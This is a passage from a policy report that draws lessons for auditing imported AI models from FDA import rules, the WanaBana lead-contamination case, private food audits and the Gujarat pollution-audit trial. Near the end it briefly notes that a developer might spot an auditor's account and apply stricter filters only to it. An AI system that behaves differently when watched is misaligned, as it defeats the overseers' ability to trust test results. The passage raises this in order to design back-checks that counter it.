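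Officials later measured between 2.16 and 6.43 parts per million of lead in the purée. Cinnamon with less than 2 parts per million can't raise a whole pouch above 2 parts per million, so either the certificate did not describe the cinnamon in those pouches or the lead came from something else. The certificate also lacked a date and a test method, which would have helped the importer judge how far to trust the result.

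### When something goes wrong

If the importer finds that the supplier does not meet the standard, it must promptly take corrective action, such as not buying from the supplier until it fixes the problem. If the importer learns of the failure other than through its own checks, for example from a customer's complaint, it must also investigate whether its programme is adequate. The FDA expected corrective action to cost importers about $1 million a year in total, compared with $245 million for verification and procedures for buying from approved suppliers.

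The importer must also re-evaluate the supplier promptly when it learns something new about the food or the supplier, and at least every three years. WanaBana learned of the lead in late October 2023 but did not re-evaluate Austrofood until January 2024. It then relied on an audit that had ended the day before it heard of the recall. The FDA had inspected the Ecuadorian plant in December and found four failings, which it said WanaBana did not properly consider. The FDA concluded that the re-evaluation was late and that the decision to keep importing the purée was not appropriate.

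### Names and records

Inspectors have to be able to find the importer, so the importer gives its name, email address and a unique identification number for each line of food on a customs entry. The FDA accepts the DUNS number, which the business information company Dun & Bradstreet issues for free. Until July 2022, importers could enter "UNK", for unknown, instead of a number.

The importer must sign and date its records and generally keep them for at least two years. When the FDA asks for records, the importer must produce them promptly and provide an English translation within a reasonable time. Records held elsewhere must be available within 24 hours. The FDA can also demand, in writing, that the importer send electronic copies, so an inspector can examine its programme without visiting.

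### Lighter duties and exemptions

Some imports get simpler checks, and others fall under different rules:

| Import | What applies |
|---|---|
| Food bought by a very small importer (under $1 million a year for human food or $2.5 million for animal food, averaged over three years and adjusted for inflation) | A written assurance from the supplier, at least every two years, that it meets the standard |
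| Food from certain small suppliers, such as egg producers with fewer than 3,000 laying hens | A written assurance every two years; larger importers must also check the supplier's compliance history |
| Finished food from a country whose safety system the FDA recognises as comparable or equivalent | Confirmation that the supplier is in good standing with its own regulator, and continued monitoring |
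| Food that an American customer will treat to remove the hazard | A notice that the hazard remains, and usually a yearly written assurance from the customer |
| Seafood and juice | Separate FDA rules for those products |
| Meat, poultry and certain egg products | Department of Agriculture rules |
| Food for research or personal consumption | No verification, if the quantity is small and nobody sells it to the public |

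The FDA justified its lighter treatment of small importers by noting that they handle little food, which limits how many people they can expose. This reasoning is weaker for AI, because a firm with little revenue can offer a free model to very many people. A threshold based on sales might therefore exempt some of the importers that matter most. But the exemption for personal consumption would work well for someone who runs a foreign model on a laptop.

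### What happens to an importer that fails

An FDA inspection may be routine, a follow-up to earlier violations, or a response to a recall, outbreak or complaint. According to the FDA's *What to Expect During a Foreign Supplier Verification Programs Inspection*, the investigator contacts the importer, confirms which products and suppliers to review, and asks for the records in writing. If there are significant problems, the importer receives written observations, and the FDA encourages the importer to reply within 15 business days with evidence of corrections.

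The next step up is a published warning letter that threatens further action. The FDA inspected WanaBana in February and March 2024 and sent its letter on 4 November, giving the company 15 working days to respond. It had acted much faster against the food, putting Austrofood's purée on an import alert for heavy metals on 6 November 2023, eight days after the recall began.

That alert concerned contaminated food, whereas import alert 99-41 is for importers that fail to comply with the verification rule. Border staff can detain these importers' food without examining it, even if nobody has found anything wrong with it. The alert's "red list" of affected firms was still empty in August 2019, according to the food-law blog Daily Intake (2019). The alert remains in use, and the FDA's *Import Alert for Industry Food Service/Conveyance* gives May 2026 as its latest publication date.

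An importer can submit evidence to free a detained shipment. The FDA tells importers who want to get off the list under alert 99-41 to apply to the compliance officer handling their case. A clean laboratory result is unlikely to be enough, because the violation is in the importer's supplier verification programme.

The most severe of these measures is refusal of entry, which the FDA can impose without first sending a warning letter if the importer appears not to have complied with the rule for that food. Importing without a proper programme is also a prohibited act under federal food law. The rule's section on consequences lists refusal and the prohibited act but no fine. For most importers, the main threat is therefore lost trade, the V in the importer's calculation.

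The federal government enforces the verification duty, and people made ill by imported food cannot sue an importer simply for breaching it. To get compensation, they have to bring an ordinary product liability claim against the maker, the importer or the shop, as they would for American food. A missing hazard analysis may help to show that the importer was careless, though having a complete analysis does not show that the food was safe.

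After the Salmonella outbreak at the Peanut Corporation of America, a domestic producer, victims and survivors received insurance money through the civil courts. Food Safety News (2010) reported that prosecutors had not yet charged the company's executives.

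## How often are importers checked, and has food become safer?

In the importer's calculation, a small firm checked its supplier only if an inspector was likely enough to catch it skipping the check. The American food system has real inspection figures, though each is a share of a different total. FDA staff can inspect the foreign plant, check shipments at the port or review the importer's files.

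### At the foreign plant

In the 2011 Act, Congress told the FDA to inspect at least 600 foreign plants in the first year and to double the number in each of the next five years, which set the target at 19,200 for 2016. The FDA has used that figure as its annual target ever since. In January 2025, GAO found that the agency had always fallen far short of it. The table gives GAO's counts. *The agency just can't achieve what is required* (Perrone, 2026), an Associated Press report, provides a newer count, which is also included. The shares are based on the roughly 125,000 foreign and 75,000 American plants subject to inspection in 2023.

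| Plants | Fiscal year (ends in September) | Inspections | Share of plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign | 2018–23, yearly average | 917 | 0.7% |
| Foreign | 2019, the peak | 1,727 | 1.4% |
| Foreign | 2021, during the pandemic | 64 | 0.05% |
| Foreign | 2025 | 1,140 | 0.9% |
| American | 2018–23, yearly average | 8,353 | 11% |

The American figure overstates how often plants were inspected. In nearly a third of those visits, the investigator could not complete the inspection, often because the plant had closed. Even allowing for that, an American plant was about ten times as likely as a foreign one to be inspected in a given year. At the 2025 rate, the FDA would need about 110 years to visit every foreign plant once.

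The FDA chooses which plants to inspect based on the type of food and the plant's record, so a factory whose shipments border staff have refused is more likely to be inspected. This is sensible, but a plant that makes an apparently harmless food and has never been in trouble can go for years without an inspection. Foreign plants also usually know when the inspector is coming, because the FDA wants to be sure they will be operating. In May 2025 the agency announced more surprise inspections abroad, but current and former staff told ProPublica this was impractical without more people.

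Money explains much of the shortfall. A foreign inspection takes two to five days and costs about $38,700, so meeting the legal target would cost around $740 million a year. In July 2024 the FDA had 432 food investigators, only 20 of whom worked mainly abroad. Those 20 made about 35% of the foreign visits, and domestic staff made the rest. In 2023 the FDA calculated that the best number of foreign inspections, in combination with its other programmes, would be 4,695 a year. It never sent that analysis to Congress and does not use the number in its planning, because it lacks the staff to reach it.

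Foreign inspections fell in 2025 because the Trump administration cut the inspectors' support staff, though it spared the inspectors. According to ProPublica, 65% of the staff in the divisions that coordinated travel and budgets left or lost their jobs. Investigators had to book their own flights and arrange their own visas, and some waited months to be reimbursed. ProPublica found nearly 30% fewer foreign inspections by the end of July than in the same months of the previous two years. To check whether slow reporting could explain the drop, it looked at domestic inspections, which go into the same database, and found that they had continued almost unchanged. Perrone's count for the full year shows a smaller fall of 17%, and a fall of nearly 35% since 2019.

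A limited inspection programme also means that investigators arrive late when something goes wrong. In 2026 the FDA traced an outbreak of cyclospora, a parasite that causes diarrhoea, to lettuce from a Taylor Farms site in Guanajuato, Mexico. The company's recall was announced on 17 July, and FDA inspectors reached the farm about a month later, for the first time since 2019. Frank Yiannas, a former head of food safety at the FDA, told Perrone that the agency has to respond fast because conditions on produce farms change quickly. The FDA still considers the farm the source, although Mexican authorities say they found no contamination there and the agency had to retract a faulty positive result from a sample taken at the border.

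### At the port

The FDA counts imports in lines. A line is one product within a shipment, so a container of pepper and cinnamon has two. Software and staff review the paperwork for every line, but inspectors physically examine very few. Food Safety News reported in 2012 that inspectors had examined 243,400 of about 10.4 million food lines in a year, or 2.3%.

The share has probably not risen since. The FDA made decisions on 75 million import lines in 2025, up from 58 million the year before, although these figures cover everything the agency regulates, including drugs and medical devices, not only food. The Examination, a newsroom that covers global health, reported in 2024 that the number of food tests at the border had fallen by about half in a decade.

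A field examination also detects less than a laboratory analysis. An inspector who opens a box can see mould or a missing label, but finding lead or salmonella takes a laboratory. In 2012 a field examination cost the FDA about $170, while a laboratory analysis cost about $2,800. At that price, laboratory tests on 1% of that year's food lines would have cost about $290 million.

These two layers of government checks, though weak, back up food importers. AI importers would have less backup, because a model doesn't pass through a port and inspectors can't enter a foreign laboratory uninvited.

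### In the importer's files

Leaman's *Understanding Foreign Supplier Regulatory Oversight in the U.S. Fresh Produce Market*, a paper for the Western Growers Association, has the best published figures on importers. The association represents American produce growers who compete with imports, so it has an interest in showing that the rule fails, but the counts come from FDA data. The FDA listed 26,660 importers in the second quarter of 2025. Between June 2017 and May 2025, it cited 4,203 companies for having no verification programme, 443 of them in 2024.

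A failure rate needs the number of inspections as its denominator, because the FDA can cite only importers it has inspected. Dividing 4,203 by 26,660 therefore doesn't show that 16% of importers ignore the rule. The citations also cover eight years and include firms that have since closed or complied, while the list covers a single quarter.

The FDA charts that number every year on its FDA-TRACK website, along with the share of importer inspections that received each of three grades. "No action indicated" is a pass, "voluntary action indicated" means the investigator recorded violations for the firm to correct, and "official action indicated" is the most serious grade. The resulting failure rate is accurate for the importers inspected but could be very different for the rest.

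The main reason is that the FDA chooses whom to inspect. Suppose that 5,000 of 25,000 importers deal in risky foods and half of them break the rule, while only a fifth of the other 20,000 do. The failure rate among all importers is then 26%. If the FDA makes 1,000 of its 1,500 inspections among the risky importers, it will find violations in 40% of its inspections. Inspections that follow a recall or an outbreak raise the observed rate in the same way.

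Other features of the inspections push the failure rate down. Investigators check the importer's records, not the factory, so an importer with good records can pass even if its supplier's factory is dirty. The FDA has also said that it educates "before and while" it regulates, so an early violation may have led to advice where a later one would count as a failure. It warns against reading too much into trends because the firms inspected one year are mostly different from those inspected the next, and the rule reached businesses of different sizes at different times. A falling failure rate could mean that importers are improving, or only that the FDA is inspecting better ones.

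The same difficulty arises with foreign plants. Leaman reports that from 2018 to 2024, there were violations of the produce safety rule in 4.3% of foreign inspections and 6.0% of domestic ones on the FDA's public dashboard. Foreign farms may be slightly cleaner, but they also usually know the inspection date in advance. The dashboard omits inspections that state agencies did or that investigators reported on paper, and these make up much of the domestic total.

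### What being caught costs

Even without a failure rate, the citations give a minimum for r, the chance that the regulator discovers missing checks. In 2024 the FDA cited 443 importers for having no programme. If none of the 26,660 importers had one, each had a 1.7% chance of being cited. If a third had no programme, the chance for each of those was 5%, and if a tenth had none, it was 17%. For the illustrative importer with $20 million in assets, checking became worthwhile once r passed 2.8%. By that standard, the FDA may well inspect enough importers to make doing no checks risky. A firm with a poor programme faces less risk, since the 443 include only firms with no programme at all.

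The other half of the incentive is V, the trade that the importer loses if the regulator catches it. The example assumed a loss of $5 million, but an importer with no programme usually gets a chance to set one up. If that is the only consequence, waiting costs it nothing extra. It can spend $200,000 on checks this year, or skip them and face perhaps a 5% chance of having to spend the same $200,000 after an inspection. A firm that cares only about money will wait, even if the chance of inspection rises to 50%.

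The FDA has stronger sanctions but makes little use of some of them. In 2011 Congress authorised it to charge importers for the cost of reinspections. According to the FDA's *Fees Assessed and Collected*, the agency carried out reinspections in fiscal 2024 but collected no fees for them, because it had promised to publish guidance for small businesses first. The FDA can also order recalls, but says it has done so only once. This is weaker evidence of neglect, since most companies recall dangerous food voluntarily, on average within four days of discovering the problem. They may do so because they know the FDA could order a recall.

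Warning letters are more common. Western Growers' *A Call for Stronger FDA Enforcement of Imported Produce at the Border* (2026) counts 361 food-related letters from 2020 to 2025, of which 81 went to importers of fresh produce that had broken the verification rule. The association infers a systemic problem among produce importers. The letters aren't enough to establish that, because they depend on where the FDA looked, and 81 in six years could equally mean that the FDA is enforcing the rule. The association's complaint about what happens after a letter is better supported. It wants the FDA to place offenders on import alert, try to bar repeat offenders from importing and start charging the fees. Any of these would raise V, and the fees would do so without more inspectors.

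### How lead got into the applesauce

WanaBana's records show that an FDA investigator found problems with its programme. Reporting by The Examination, *The New York Times* and the Ecuadorian newspaper *El Universo* shows how little supported that programme.

In the early summer of 2023, a routine screening found lead in the blood of Nicole Peterson and Thomas Duong's two small children in North Carolina. Within weeks the levels had doubled. The three-year-old daughter reached 24 micrograms per decilitre, nearly seven times the level at which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) becomes concerned, and her younger brother reached 21. Health officials searched the family's home and the children's day care without finding a source. When the parents' tests came back normal, they began to suspect a food that only the children ate, cinnamon applesauce in foil pouches. State officials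 tested the pouches, and a recall of about three million followed in late October. According to GAO, 566 children had raised lead levels, across 44 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico.

The cinnamon had come from Sri Lanka to Ecuador, where a mill ground it. The FDA thinks someone probably added lead chromate there, a powder that dishonest traders use to colour spices or add bulk. The mill's owner denies it, and investigators found contaminated cinnamon at his customers' premises but not at the mill. The ground spice then changed hands twice before reaching Austrofood, which mixed it into the purée. The likely culprit was therefore several steps up the supply chain from Austrofood, the company WanaBana had a duty to verify.

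Several people could have found the lead before the children ate it:

| Who | What happened |
|---|---|
| Ecuador's food safety agency | It had never tested cinnamon for toxins, and nearly half its laboratory equipment was out of service when the FDA asked for help |
| Austrofood | It tested neither the cinnamon nor the purée, and relied on a certificate from its supplier |
| A private auditor | It gave Austrofood an A+ for safety at a time when the pouches were poisoning American children |
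| FDA plant inspectors | They visited in 2019, when Austrofood sent no cinnamon products to the United States, and returned nearly five years later, after the recall |
| Border staff | There is no sign that anyone tested the pouches in Miami or Baltimore |
| WanaBana | It left lead out of its hazard analysis and accepted a cinnamon certificate that named no test method |

Audits usually cover the hazards the importer has identified, so when WanaBana left out lead, the auditor had no particular reason to look for it. The FDA's inspectors could not have visited the mill, because they can inspect only foreign companies that ship directly to the United States. Neal Fortin, a food law specialist at Michigan State University, told The Examination that the American system rests largely on "an honor system".

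WanaBana was also poorly placed to check Austrofood, because Austrofood's own officers led it. An importer's strongest leverage over a supplier is its ability to stop buying, and WanaBana had little reason to use that against a company run by the same people. This may help explain why it waited eleven weeks after the recall to re-evaluate Austrofood and kept importing the purée, though carelessness would also explain both. The FDA's warning letter did not list the shared management among the violations.

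A foreign AI developer could easily set up the same arrangement by opening a small domestic subsidiary and making it the importer of record. The government would gain a domestic address to write to and a company to sue, but no independent check on how the developer tested its model. The government would also need to ensure that the subsidiary had enough assets to pay for harm.

The recall was incomplete. *Beyond the Headlines*, a presentation for the food industry by Stalker, Stolowski and Philpott (2026), reports that the FDA sent Dollar Tree a warning letter in June 2024 for leaving recalled pouches on its shelves. Peterson and Duong have sued Dollar Tree and WanaBana. The contamination came to light through their children's blood tests, which had nothing to do with the import system.

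### A weak rule or weak enforcement?

When an importer's checks miss a problem, either the rule was too weak or nobody enforced it, and the two failures need different remedies. If an importer that fully complied with the rule would have caught the problem, the failure was in enforcement.

Following the rules would probably have caught the lead in WanaBana's case. The FDA says the company should have identified lead as a hazard, and warnings about ingredient tampering had been in federal regulations for years. An importer that took the hazard seriously could have sent one pouch to a laboratory, and the purée contained so much lead that any competent test would have found it. Enforcement could also have helped. An investigator who opened WanaBana's file in early 2023 would have noticed the missing audit and the undated certificate, even without suspecting the cinnamon, and would have had reason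 to ask what else was missing.

But the rule made the mistake easy, because it let WanaBana decide which hazards mattered and which checks to use, and it did not require anyone to test food for lead. Scott Faber, who lobbied for grocery manufacturers while the FDA's new powers were taking shape, told The Examination that he had fended off proposals for more sampling and testing. In 2022 the FDA asked Congress for authority to set limits on heavy metals and to make baby-food manufacturers test for them, but Congress did not act. With a testing requirement, the children's safety would not have depended on whether one small company had thought of lead.

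In 2023 an FDA investigator visited a Chinese maker of soy protein powder that had been shipping to the United States without scrutiny. The inspection report, which ProPublica obtained, describes live insects in the workshop and rusty pipes dripping into a water tank. The company had also faked its bacteria tests to "satisfy the customer specifications". An importer that reviewed those test records, one of the four checks the rule allows, would have complied without discovering any of this. The rule does make a yearly audit the default for hazards as serious as salmonella. An auditor might have noticed the insects, but it is less certain that they would have spotted the forged results.

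The rule is least effective against dangers that nobody expects. In August 2025, customs officers using a general screening device at a port detected caesium-137, a radioactive substance, in shrimp from Indonesia. The reported source was an industrial site near the processor. Stalker and colleagues think the amount was so small that the supply chain was unlikely to have reported it, and that an importer could reasonably have left radioactivity out of its hazard analysis. According to Western Growers, the FDA then required safety certificates for shrimp and spices from parts of Indonesia, the first time it had used its power to demand them for particular foods.

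The 4,203 importers with no programme are the clearest sign of weak enforcement. Yet better enforcement would not have stopped the shrimp and might not have exposed the forged tests. These cases suggest that a duty on AI importers should come with a published list of specific tests, such as whether a model recommends dangerous doses of medicine, so that importers do not have to think of every hazard themselves. A government would still want to do some testing of its own for hazards missing from the list.

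### Has the rule reduced illness?

The FDA does not know whether the importer rule has made food safer. In January 2026, GAO reported that the agency had not analysed whether any of the nine main rules it issued under the 2011 Act, including the importer rule, helps to prevent illness. Officials told GAO that they had put implementing the rules ahead of assessing them. The FDA began choosing measures for assessing the rules in 2016 but never finished. It created an office to do this work in 2024, but key staff were laid off in 2025, and by May of that year the office no longer existed.

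The FDA's stated goal for the importer rule is to lower the risk of illness from imported food. Its progress page gives no figure for that goal, and the agency explains there that it and the CDC are still working on a way to measure it. Collecting the data has meanwhile become harder. ProPublica reported that in July 2025 the government cut its main surveillance network for foodborne disease from eight illnesses to two, salmonella and a common type of E. coli. A CDC spokesperson had called the wider surveillance duplicative.

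The FDA does measure compliance. GAO notes that between 2018 and 2024, a high share of inspected food factories had the written safety plan that the law requires. Austrofood's written plan, however, did not mention lead.

The number of recalls comes closest to measuring outcomes. The FDA attributed nearly 70 in fiscal 2024 to imported human food. It is hard to say whether that is high or low, because a recall can mean that an importer let something dangerous in, or that its checks worked and found the danger sooner. The count also grows with the amount of food that Americans import. Leaman reports that imports made up 9.7% of the fresh vegetables available in 1990 and 36.3% in 2024, so a constant number of recalls would mean a falling rate. A count of all food recalls, such as the more than 480 that Perrone reported for fiscal 2026 by early September, is even less useful for judging importers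 because it includes American products.

A proper study would have to compare foods under the rule with foods outside it. Some useful comparisons are possible because importers came under the rule at different times from May 2017, while seafood and juice stayed under older rules of their own. If contamination fell among newly covered imports but not among the others, the rule would be a plausible cause. But the factory and farm rules took effect for many of the same suppliers at around the same time, so a fall might be due to those rules instead. The pandemic then disrupted both trade and inspection. Shipment refusals would also be a poor measure of contamination, because border staff examine the shipments they already suspect, and better targeting would raise refusals even if contamination stayed the same.

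The FDA could have avoided that last problem by testing a small random sample of imported food every year, starting before 2017. Testing 2,000 shipments at $2,800 each would have cost $5.6 million a year, about 1% of what the FDA expected the rule to cost importers. That would have been enough to detect a big change in a common contaminant, though not in a rare one like the lead in the cinnamon. A government that plans a verification duty for AI could likewise test a random sample of foreign models and the products built on them for a year or two before the duty begins.

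## Can private auditors do the checking?

The FDA visits about one foreign food plant in a hundred each year, so an importer that wants its supplier's factory inspected usually has to rely on a private auditor. According to Food Safety News' *Process and substance in third party food safety audits* (2014), private auditors check many thousands of food operations a year, possibly more than governments inspect.

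The buyer requires the audit, but the supplier normally hires and pays the auditor. *Oversight in Private Food Safety Auditing* (Lytton and McAllister, 2014) points out that suppliers want the cheapest certificate they can get, which gives auditors a reason to be less rigorous. The importer rule's ban on tying auditors' pay to their findings doesn't help much if an auditor who reports too many problems loses next year's contract. The buyer may not object to a lenient audit either, since it needs a clean report for its own files.

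Auditors also check less than buyers tend to think. Doug Powell, a food safety professor at Kansas State University, says an audit is a snapshot, while buyers often believe the auditor has verified every product and process. Auditors usually do not check for hazards the client has not named, such as the lead in WanaBana's pouches.

### How the FDA vets auditors

The 2011 Act required the FDA to set up a system for vetting the auditors of imported food. Joining it is voluntary. According to FDA's *Accredited Third-Party Certification Program*, the agency recognises accreditation bodies, these bodies accredit auditing firms, and the firms inspect foreign plants and certify those that comply. Before accrediting a firm, an accreditation body must watch a representative sample of the firm's work. Afterwards it must monitor the firm and tell the FDA if it withdraws the accreditation.

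Leaman describes the auditing chain for fresh produce, which has three recognised accreditors and ten accredited auditing firms. Applying as an accreditor cost $53,520 in fiscal 2025. The FDA must evaluate each accreditor within its five-year term and can demand its records, but does not have to read them. The auditing firms also do "consultative" audits, which help a plant prepare for the real one, and the FDA sees those reports only if it asks.

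The FDA is three steps away from the factory floor, and learns about each step mainly from the one above it. The chain should keep incompetent auditors out, but the plant can still choose among the accredited firms, so a firm can win business by being lenient.

The FDA can require a certificate for a particular food, as it did for shrimp from parts of Indonesia. An importer can also use its suppliers' certificates to enter the Voluntary Qualified Importer Program, which offers quicker review and fewer examinations at the border. Leaman counted only seven companies in the program in 2025. The public list for fiscal 2026, FDA's *Voluntary Qualified Importer Program (VQIP)*, has nine, including Costco and the tuna company StarKist. Members may ask the FDA to leave them off the list, but probably few have, since the agency expected at most nine applicants in its *Food Safety Modernization Act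 Voluntary Qualified Importer Program User Fee Rate* (2025).

The nine members are about one in every 3,000 importers. The annual fee of $9,620 can't have deterred many large companies, though certifying suppliers also costs money. More likely, few joined because the fast lane saves little time when border staff physically examine so little food anyway. A fast lane for AI importers with certified suppliers would attract just as few members unless the ordinary route were slow or uncertain.

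### High marks before an outbreak

The Peanut Corporation of America caused a salmonella outbreak in 2008 and 2009 that made at least 691 people ill. Alonso-Zaldivar (2009) reported at least nine deaths. In 2008 the private auditor AIB International had rated the company's Georgia and Texas plants "superior", according to Supermarket News. Kellogg testified that it had relied on AIB's audits of the Georgia plant.

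Nestlé had sent its own auditors to the Georgia plant in 2002 and the Texas plant in 2006. They found rodent droppings, insects and no plan for hazards such as salmonella, and Nestlé refused to buy, according to CIDRAP News' *Lawmakers grill food companies over use of tainted ingredients* (2009). Food Engineering's *There's plenty of blame to go around* reports that Representative Bart Stupak said at a hearing in Congress that the conclusions were "completely different" when the audited company was not paying the auditors.

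The comparison is suggestive but imperfect, because the audits were years apart and AIB had done a standard hygiene audit costing about $1,000. Nestlé also had a reason to look hard, since it was deciding whether to put the peanuts into its own products. AIB's president replied, in Food Engineering's *AIB claims mass media left out important information* (2009), that another auditor had also given the peanut company a glowing report in 2008. That partly defends AIB, but it also suggests that the problem extended beyond one auditor.

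The buyers were partly at fault. Representative Henry Waxman told them that an earlier private audit of the Georgia plant had recorded no critical control points, the production steps where a plant eliminates a hazard. A buyer that read more than the grade would have learned that the company had no plan for killing salmonella.

Jensen Farms, a Colorado cantaloupe grower, had even better marks. *Auditor gave cantaloupe farm high marks before Listeria outbreak* (CIDRAP News, 2012) reports scores of 95% in August 2010 and 96% in July 2011. Within weeks of the second audit, its melons caused a listeria outbreak that sickened 146 people and killed 30 of them. The FDA found listeria in 13 of 39 samples from the facility.

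Between the two audits, the farm had stopped using chlorine in its wash water, which the FDA later named as a probable cause. The second auditor noted that the water contained no antimicrobial, but the farm's score rose by a point. The other probable cause was the processing equipment, second-hand potato machinery that was hard to clean. The farm had bought it partly because the first auditor had advised replacing the cooler.

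The auditors scored the farm against ordinary industry practice. The FDA had published draft guidance on melons in 2009, but guidance isn't binding, so the farm lost no points for ignoring it. "Guidelines are opinions," the head of the auditing firm told congressional staff. An auditor with that attitude would be of little use for AI where safety standards are voluntary. *2011 Listeria Cantaloupe Outbreak* (Marler 2012), by the victims' lawyer, quotes a letter in which House Democrats also complained that the auditors announced their visits, stayed only briefly, did not make sure the farm fixed its problems and reported nothing to the FDA.

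Powell, Erdozain and colleagues (2013) find this pattern more widely. In *Audits and inspections are never enough*, they report that many outbreaks involved firms with acceptable audit ratings. That is weaker evidence against audits than it sounds. Suppose 95 in 100 plants get top marks, and one in 1,000 of those causes an outbreak, compared with one in 100 of the rest. Plants with lower marks are then ten times as likely to cause an outbreak, but about two thirds of outbreaks still come from plants with top marks because there are so many more of them.

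A list of outbreaks therefore can't show whether audit scores predict contamination. Testing that requires taking independent measurements at many audited plants, including those where nothing went wrong, and comparing them with the auditors' findings. The best study of this kind concerns factory pollution.

### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to hire a private firm to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. A firm could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors that cheated. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while honest measurements at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the samples.

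Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to hire such a firm. They chose 233 at random for the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system ran for two years and had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
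- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to do the work properly and make a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

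Towards the end, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system, where auditors did not know this could happen. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' measurements under both systems.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings that auditors put just below the legal limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings that the colleges found in that range | 19% | 14% |
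| Readings for all pollutants that auditors wrongly reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine solid matter in the air), while the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors were evidently making up plausible figures below the limit.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants where they had the new terms. The improvement therefore did not come from hiring more honest firms. This is encouraging for regulators, who can change auditors' contracts more easily than they can make auditors more honest.

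Plants under the new system also polluted less than those under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network to which the economists belong, reports a cut of 28%. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank by a third to a half.

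The dirtiest plants made the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator's penalties, which gave the dirtiest plants the most to lose from honest reports. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or had the power cut off in over 70% of cases. It did so in fewer than 10% of cases for plants just over the limit.

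The trial tested the four parts as a package, so it can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, though the researchers did not randomise that change. They also warn that the back-checkers might start colluding with the auditors over a longer period. They tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 a plant and brought benefits of $7,300.

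Gujarat's regulator approved the changes in 2012 and adopted them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development programmes. Software now assigns auditors at random across the state. According to J-PAL, the plants pay the auditors again, but at a fixed price and without choosing their auditor. A government could therefore copy the system without a large public budget.

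### Who audits AI developers

The nearest AI equivalent to a food safety certificate is certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. It covers how a company manages AI, including who is responsible for the risks, how the company assesses them and what records it keeps. The company chooses and pays a private firm to certify it. Anthropic announced its certificate, issued by Schellman, in January 2025. The ANSI National Accreditation Board, one of the accreditors that the FDA recognises for food, accredits Schellman. As with food, an accreditor approves the certifier and the certifier checks the company, but no government agency oversees the accreditor.

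Such a certificate is evidence that a company has a procedure for assessing risk, but getting one doesn't involve testing whether a particular model gives dangerous medical advice. To test the models themselves, developers turn to specialists such as METR, a Californian non-profit that measures whether models can carry out long or dangerous tasks on their own. METR has tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models with the companies' cooperation. It has said that it takes no payment from developers for this work, although it has used free access and computing credits. Taking no fee removes one source of conflict of interest, but a tester that depends on a developer's goodwill could still lose its access by displeasing the developer.

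The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commits signatories that develop the most capable models to using independent outside evaluators, except in some cases, such as when they can't find a qualified one. The developers choose the evaluators themselves. The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included no Chinese developer.

Developers outside the United States and Europe have had some independent scrutiny. Alibaba's cloud division holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. In 2025, METR published tests of models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, which it could run without the companies' help because the weights were public. Neither gives an importer the equivalent of an on-site food audit, because a certificate for a cloud business contains little about how the company tested a particular model, and a tester working from published weights can't inspect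 the developer's training data or internal test results.

### What an AI audit rule could copy

Central payment may suit AI better than it suited factories, because many importers use the same model. Suppose 200 American companies run one Chinese model and each would have to spend $200,000 checking it, as in the earlier example. Separate checks would cost $40 million in total. If a regulator instead charged each company an equal share of one thorough $2 million audit, each would pay $10,000, half the price of the fake file in that example. But the regulator would need to know who the importers are, and companies that quietly download the weights would pay nothing.

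Random assignment requires enough competent auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, whereas few organisations can test the most advanced models thoroughly. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where auditors need time to learn a client's business, as AI auditors surely do. An assigned auditor can test an open-weight model without the developer's consent, but a company that keeps its model on its own servers can refuse an auditor it didn't pick. The regulator could then do no more than forbid importers to buy from it. That threat might work for a big market, but a small one would probably lose the service.

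Back-checks should be easier for AI models than for factories. A second team can download the same open-weight file and repeat the tests, while the colleges in Gujarat had to measure a factory whose emissions had changed since the audit. Because a model's answers vary between attempts, the team would compare failure rates over many attempts. If a model runs on the developer's servers, the developer would have to keep the audited version available. The developer might also recognise the auditor's account and apply stricter filters to it, much as a plant that knows the audit date can run its pollution controls that day. Back-checkers could avoid this by using ordinary customer accounts.

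Paying auditors for accuracy works only when others can repeat their measurements. For example, one auditor can report how often a model recommends a dangerous dose, and a second can check the figure. No such measure exists for whether a developer takes safety seriously or protects its files well, so an accuracy bonus would push auditors towards questions they can answer with a number. A flat fee would be safer for the other questions.

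Audit reports also have to reach someone who will act on them. Gujarat's auditors reported to a regulator that could cut off a plant's electricity, while Jensen Farms' auditors told no public authority about the missing antimicrobial. An AI rule could require every report to go to the regulator as well as the importer, but the regulator could punish only the importer. A developer that doesn't sell access to its model would lose little from a bad report.

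## Can a foreign regulator's approval replace checks on each supplier?

A private auditor usually needs the supplier's consent and is paid by the supplier, but the supplier's own government can inspect the factory without consent and shut it down if inspectors find problems. An importing country may therefore do better to check that the foreign government inspects its factories properly than to inspect every factory itself. A formal finding that another country's safety system gives the same level of protection is called equivalence.

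The legal basis is Article 4 of the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, which took effect in 1995. A member must accept another member's safety measures, even if they differ from its own, when the exporting country "objectively demonstrates" that they achieve the level of protection the importing country has set. On request, the exporting country must also give the importing country reasonable access for inspections and tests.

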